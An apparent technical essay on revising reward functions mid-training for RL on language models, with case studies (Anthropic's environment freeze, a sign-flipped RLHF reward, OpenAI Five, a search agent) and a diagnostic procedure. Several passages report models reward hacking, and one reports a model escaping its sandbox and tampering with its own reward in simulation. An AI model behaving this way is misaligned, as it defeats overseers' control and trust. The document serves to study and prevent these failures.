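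Correcting the reward alone might have left the habits in place. If a faulty grader gave an extra 0.2 to answers with a note and the corrected grader ignores notes, two equally good answers, one with a note and one without, now get the same score. Training then neither encourages nor discourages notes. A KL penalty would pull the policy back towards its reference model, but only slowly if its weight is small. The team could subtract points for notes, but like the earlier length penalty, this works only if the policy still writes some answers without them. A penalty in the environments that mention a reviewer might also fail to carry over to the other tasks.

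Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes the learned habit directly. Some of it may survive, because the earlier policy had also trained under the faulty reward and may already have had a weak, unnoticed tendency towards it. If the checkpoint is complete, it also restores the critic, the optimiser's running averages and the normalisation statistics from the same moment. Going back discards everything useful the policy learned in those three days. Engineers still have to change the reward, or the policy can learn the habit again.

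Four runs would show how much the rollback contributed:

| Starting checkpoint | Old environments | Corrected environments |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | Do the habits get worse? | Does the new reward remove the habits? |
| Three days earlier | Do the habits return? | Anthropic's choice |

Anthropic reports only the run that combined a rollback with corrected environments. Without a run that used the corrected environments but no rollback, nobody can tell whether the rollback was necessary. Cursor reported changing the reward for its coding model Composer without mentioning a rollback.

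A separate experiment gives some reason not to leave such habits in place. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. It had misbehaved less before this training. The experiment shows that exploitable rewards can affect a model's behavior far outside the training tasks, but it did not test how to reverse those effects.

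### A month without changes

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. The company also traced accidental training on the model's chain of thought to several misconfigurations in the software that ran its environments.

In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software, and every reward and environment had to meet a common specification. The review flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each had to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run.

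The 10% figure shows that faulty rewards were common, but it doesn't measure how much damage they did or how much the freeze improved later models. Under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. A certificate also needs to be tied to a particular version, because if someone edits the grader a week after certification, the policy is training on a reward that the reviewers have not checked.

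### The reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes one of the best-known failures in RLHF, which occurred in a run meant to teach a language model to write text with positive sentiment. Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The net effect was a model that sought low ratings while staying close to natural language, as if it were maximising

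−r(x,y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With the reward's sign flipped, the optimal policy makes an answer's probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(−r(x,y)/β), so the fluent answers that people liked least became the most likely. The labellers correctly followed their instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and these ratings trained the model to produce it. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

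The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord. An engineer could also have caught the error more easily by sending one clearly good answer and one clearly bad answer through the whole scoring path, because the bad one would have scored higher. A chart of the reversed reward would not have revealed the error, since it would have risen steadily as the policy got better at earning that reward. The check has to use the number that the training code finally uses, because a reward model can be correct while the code after it reverses the sign.

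There is no evidence in the account that the sign changed partway through the run. It is an example of a code change that unintentionally created a new version of the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues had several problems with updating the reward model during training. A bug in data collection, reward-model training or policy training could break the whole system, and they often had to train the reward model and policy separately to find it. They also often did not discover a decline in label quality until a run had ended, when the reward model had already learned from the bad labels. Based on experience rather than a controlled comparison, they recommend collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

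### Ten months of changes in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes, and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted ten months while the game, the network and the training code kept changing. The team made more than twenty major changes without restarting, a practice they called surgery.

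Most of these changes added items, actions or observations. The reward stayed mostly as the researchers first designed it, with minor adjustments when the game was updated. However, a setting called team spirit changed it substantially by controlling how much of each hero's reward was shared equally among the team. If one hero earned 1 and the other four earned nothing, a team spirit of 0 gave that hero the full 1, while a team spirit of 1 gave all five heroes 0.2. The researchers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 over the run.

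The researchers used two precautions that could also help after a reward change. They phased in new game features by raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%. If the policy's skill fell, they reverted the change and tried again more slowly. After surgery, they set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimiser's running averages and the mix of games could settle before the policy changed. A critic can't adapt at a learning rate of zero, so after a reward change it would still need the refitting described earlier.

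After the project ended, the team trained a new policy, called Rerun, in the final version of the game with the final network. Rerun used about 20% of the original run's compute and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower skill.

This suggests that a policy carried through many changes can end up worse than a fresh one, but it doesn't show that reward changes were responsible. Rerun also avoided months of experimental settings and started with a larger network than the original run did. Its reward changed too, because the team raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks. Starting again after every change would have been impractical. The researchers roughly estimated that this would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40.

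Rerun also showed that the order of changes can matter. It had access from the start to Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and can be picked up by an enemy. Skill declined when the heroes began to use the item, but kept improving in a run without it. The original policy had encountered the item only after team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that at lower values of team spirit, the item made rewards too variable for the critic to predict reliably. If so, whether the change did harm depended on the reward, and a team should test a change with the reward that will be in use when it takes effect.

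For a short period, the team had picked the value of team spirit at random for each game and given it to the policy as a set of 128 learned numbers. After dropping the idea, they fed the policy one fixed set of these numbers for the rest of the run. Much later, someone replaced them with zeros, and the modified policy won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one. The improvement was visible only in the win rate. The shaped reward barely differed between the two policies, which may be why training had never found the improvement.

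### Revised rewards for a search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, is a book-length catalogue of failures subtitled *What Broke & Why*. Its runs used one or a few graphics processors, and most of the failures have nothing to do with a changed reward. The clearest exception is an agent with 4 billion parameters that answered questions using a search tool. Its reward went through four versions:

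| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | Levelled off around step 2,000, below a smaller published agent |
| Partial credit for overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Training became more stable, but the agent often answered from memory |
| F1 plus four terms for search behaviour | Reward rose while accuracy fell, then training collapsed around step 1,302 |
| F1 plus behaviour terms that count only if the answer is at least partly correct | The reward hacking stopped |

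With the third reward, the agent's average accuracy fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while its reward rose to about 0.50. It was collecting points for well-supported, efficient searches without getting the answers right. Verma at first suspected the limit on answer length and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The fourth reward multiplies the behaviour terms by a gate:

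reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·behaviour

If the behaviour terms add up to 0.4, a completely wrong answer earned 0.4 under the old sum and now earns 0. A fully correct one earns 1 + 0.73×0.4 = 1.29. Some of the behaviour terms are penalties, so a wrong answer that took twenty pointless searches is no longer penalised for them. Verma also warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the agent gets no guidance.

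None of these comparisons isolates the switch between rewards, so the results are better evidence about which reward works than about how to switch. A later series of runs on coding tasks has a similar limitation. One revision added partial rewards and produced the first stable learning signal, but it also changed how the loss was averaged over tokens.

### Changes that leave no announcement

A grader can fail without stopping the run. Verma lists a trap in which the reward function returns no value and the training code silently records a score of 0. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct and the grader starts to crash on one answer in five, at random. The average reward falls from 0.60 to 0.48, although the policy hasn't changed. If the grader crashes mostly on long-running programs, the policy also learns to avoid writing them. The training code should treat a missing score as an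 error instead of recording a 0.

Four other faults are plausible and easy to check for, but there seems to be no published account of any of them changing the reward in a running job.

**A hosted judge changes.** If the judge runs on another company's servers, the provider may update the model without changing its name, and the team's records of its own code and settings will show no change. A team can detect an update by rescoring 200 saved answers every few hours. If repeated scores for one answer typically differ by 0.1, the average difference over 200 answers has a standard error of about 0.1/√200 = 0.007, so a shift of 0.03 would be easy to detect. The average can miss a change in ranking, so the team should also count how many pairs of answers change order. Using a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, reduces the risk.

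**Workers run different grader code.** Suppose the correct answer is 0.5 and the policy writes 1/2. The old grader compares text and gives 0, while the new one compares values and gives 1. If a quarter of the workers still run the old code, this answer scores 0 a quarter of the time, which looks like random noise. Verma documents two related faults. Settings made in a terminal session may not reach the worker processes, and a container can load an outdated copy of a model's weights. These faults occurred in other parts of the training system, but they could also affect a grader's settings or weights.

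A reward schedule can restart by mistake when a crashed job resumes. Suppose a penalty coefficient rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 over 10,000 steps. If the job crashes at step 8,000 and reloads the network but not the step counter, the coefficient drops from 0.4 to 0. The logged reward jumps, and the policy can relearn the behaviour that the penalty had suppressed. Losing the normaliser statistics can cause a similar jump. After every restart, the job should calculate the correct coefficient from the total number of steps and compare it with the one in use.

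**The tests change.** Suppose a program passes all ten of its tests and earns a reward of 1. Someone then adds two tests for unusual inputs, and the program fails one of them. Its reward drops to 0 under an all-or-nothing rule, or to 11/12 (about 0.92) under a fractional rule. The new tests may well be an improvement, but they create a new reward version even if the grader's code is identical, so the version label has to cover the test files too.

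### Separating a changed reward from a changed policy

When the logged reward moves, the main diagnostic is to score saved outputs from before the change with the new reward version. Suppose the average rises from 0.60 to 0.72 around the time of a grader update, and the old outputs score 0.75 with the new grader. Then

0.72 − 0.60 = (0.75 − 0.60) + (0.72 − 0.75) = 0.15 − 0.03

Switching to the new grader raised the score by 0.15, while changes in the policy lowered it by 0.03. The chart therefore shows an increase of 0.12, even though the policy has become slightly worse by the new standard.

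If the old grader is still available, the team can also use it to score the new outputs. Suppose they average 0.58:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| New outputs | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The policy has declined by both standards, so the decline doesn't depend on which grader is right.

A change in the policy can also lower its average reward under the old grader while raising it under the new one. In the first section's example, a length penalty was added when 90% of answers were long. The average reward was 0.79 with the old grader and 0.34 with the new one. If the policy then learns to write short answers half the time, with the same accuracy for each length, it averages 0.75 with the old grader and 0.50 with the new one. The logged reward has fallen from 0.79 to 0.50, even though the policy has gained 0.16 under the new grader. An engineer who saw only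 the logged reward might cancel a change that was working.

The calculation needs some care:

- Both sets of outputs should answer the same prompts. Otherwise, a change in the mix of tasks will look like a change in the policy.
- The team has to save everything the grader read, including files, tool results and any random seeds, as well as the answer itself.
- A noisy judge should score each output several times.
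- The sample has to be large enough. With scores of 0 or 1 and 1,000 separate prompts for each policy, the standard error of the policy's change is about 0.02, so a loss of 0.03 could be chance. Using the same prompts for both policies usually reduces this error.

The old version of a hosted judge may no longer exist. The team can still do the first calculation with saved scores for the old outputs, because it only needs to run the new version, but it can't fill in the bottom-left cell of the table.

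The extra 0.15 might come from a repaired parser that now recognises correct answers, or from a judge that has become too lenient. To tell which grader is better, someone has to read a sample of the answers whose scores changed.

### A procedure for changing a reward

The same comparison is useful before a planned change. The table sets out a full procedure and the support for each step.

| Step | Action | Support |
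|---|---|---|
| 1. Tag | Attach a reward version to every score | Engineering judgment, prompted by documented configuration faults |
| 2. Trial | Score saved outputs with both versions | Exact arithmetic for those outputs; indirect evidence that rejecting bad updates helps |
| 3. Starting point | Keep the latest checkpoint or go back | One industrial case, without a comparison run |
| 4. Branch | Train briefly with each version from the same checkpoint | Engineering judgment; OpenAI Five's phased changes are similar |
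| 5. Evaluate | Measure quality without using either reward | Evidence from several experiments in which reward rose and quality fell |
| 6. Roll back | Follow a rule written before the change | Engineering judgment; no tests of particular thresholds |

The tag should identify everything that makes up the reward version. Verma recommends storing a manifest, a file of software versions and settings, with each checkpoint. The book's example manifest records the evaluation script and the KL coefficient, but a team that copied it would need to add fields for the training grader, the judge's prompt and the other reward coefficients.

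The trial should include ordinary outputs, known exploits and a few pairs of answers in which one is clearly better. It should compare averages, spreads and rankings separately for each type of task. The strongest evidence for this step comes from the EvoRS experiments in the previous section, where being able to reject an update helped in role-play but made little difference in writing.

The branch run is meant to show what the policy will learn next, which a trial on saved outputs can't do. The team copies one checkpoint and trains one branch with the old reward and another with the new one, using the same prompts and settings. In each branch, stored rewards and the critic have to match that branch's reward. If the policy has already learned to exploit the fault, a third branch can start from an earlier checkpoint with the new reward. Anthropic's account lacks this kind of comparison.

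A 100-step branch could reveal a reversed sign, a broken grader or immediate instability, but it would probably miss slower failures. Verma's search agent did well at step 500, had lost accuracy by step 1,000 and collapsed only around step 1,302. Evaluation therefore has to continue after the new reward goes into the main run.

That evaluation should use a measure that neither reward version affects, such as an answer key, human comparisons or the win rate in a game. It also needs a large enough sample. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, where an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 500 questions, the margin is about 4.4 points. Even then, two evaluations of the same search agent on 500 questions per dataset averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not established why. Branches are comparable only if they are all evaluated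 with the same script, prompts and settings.

The rollback rule should allow for sampling error. Suppose a team evaluates a policy before and after a change on two separate sets of 500 questions, and its true accuracy stays at 50%. A rule that reverses the change after any measured fall of more than 2 points would cancel a harmless change about a quarter of the time. Raising the limit to 6 points would reduce that to about 3%, but the rule would miss smaller real losses. Using the same questions for both evaluations, or using more questions, allows a tighter limit.

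A run should stop without waiting for an evaluation after failures such as missing scores, invalid numbers or a known bad answer outscoring a good one. When the signs are less certain, Verma recommends acting on combinations of them. Low variety in the policy's output triggers only a warning if accuracy on unseen questions is still rising, but a sudden rise in KL divergence together with falling accuracy is a reason to stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.

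To be able to roll back a reward change, the team has to save a complete checkpoint just before it, containing the policy, critic, optimiser, normaliser statistics, schedule counters, stored data and reward version. Restoring only the policy would leave it mismatched with a critic and settings from the failed reward.
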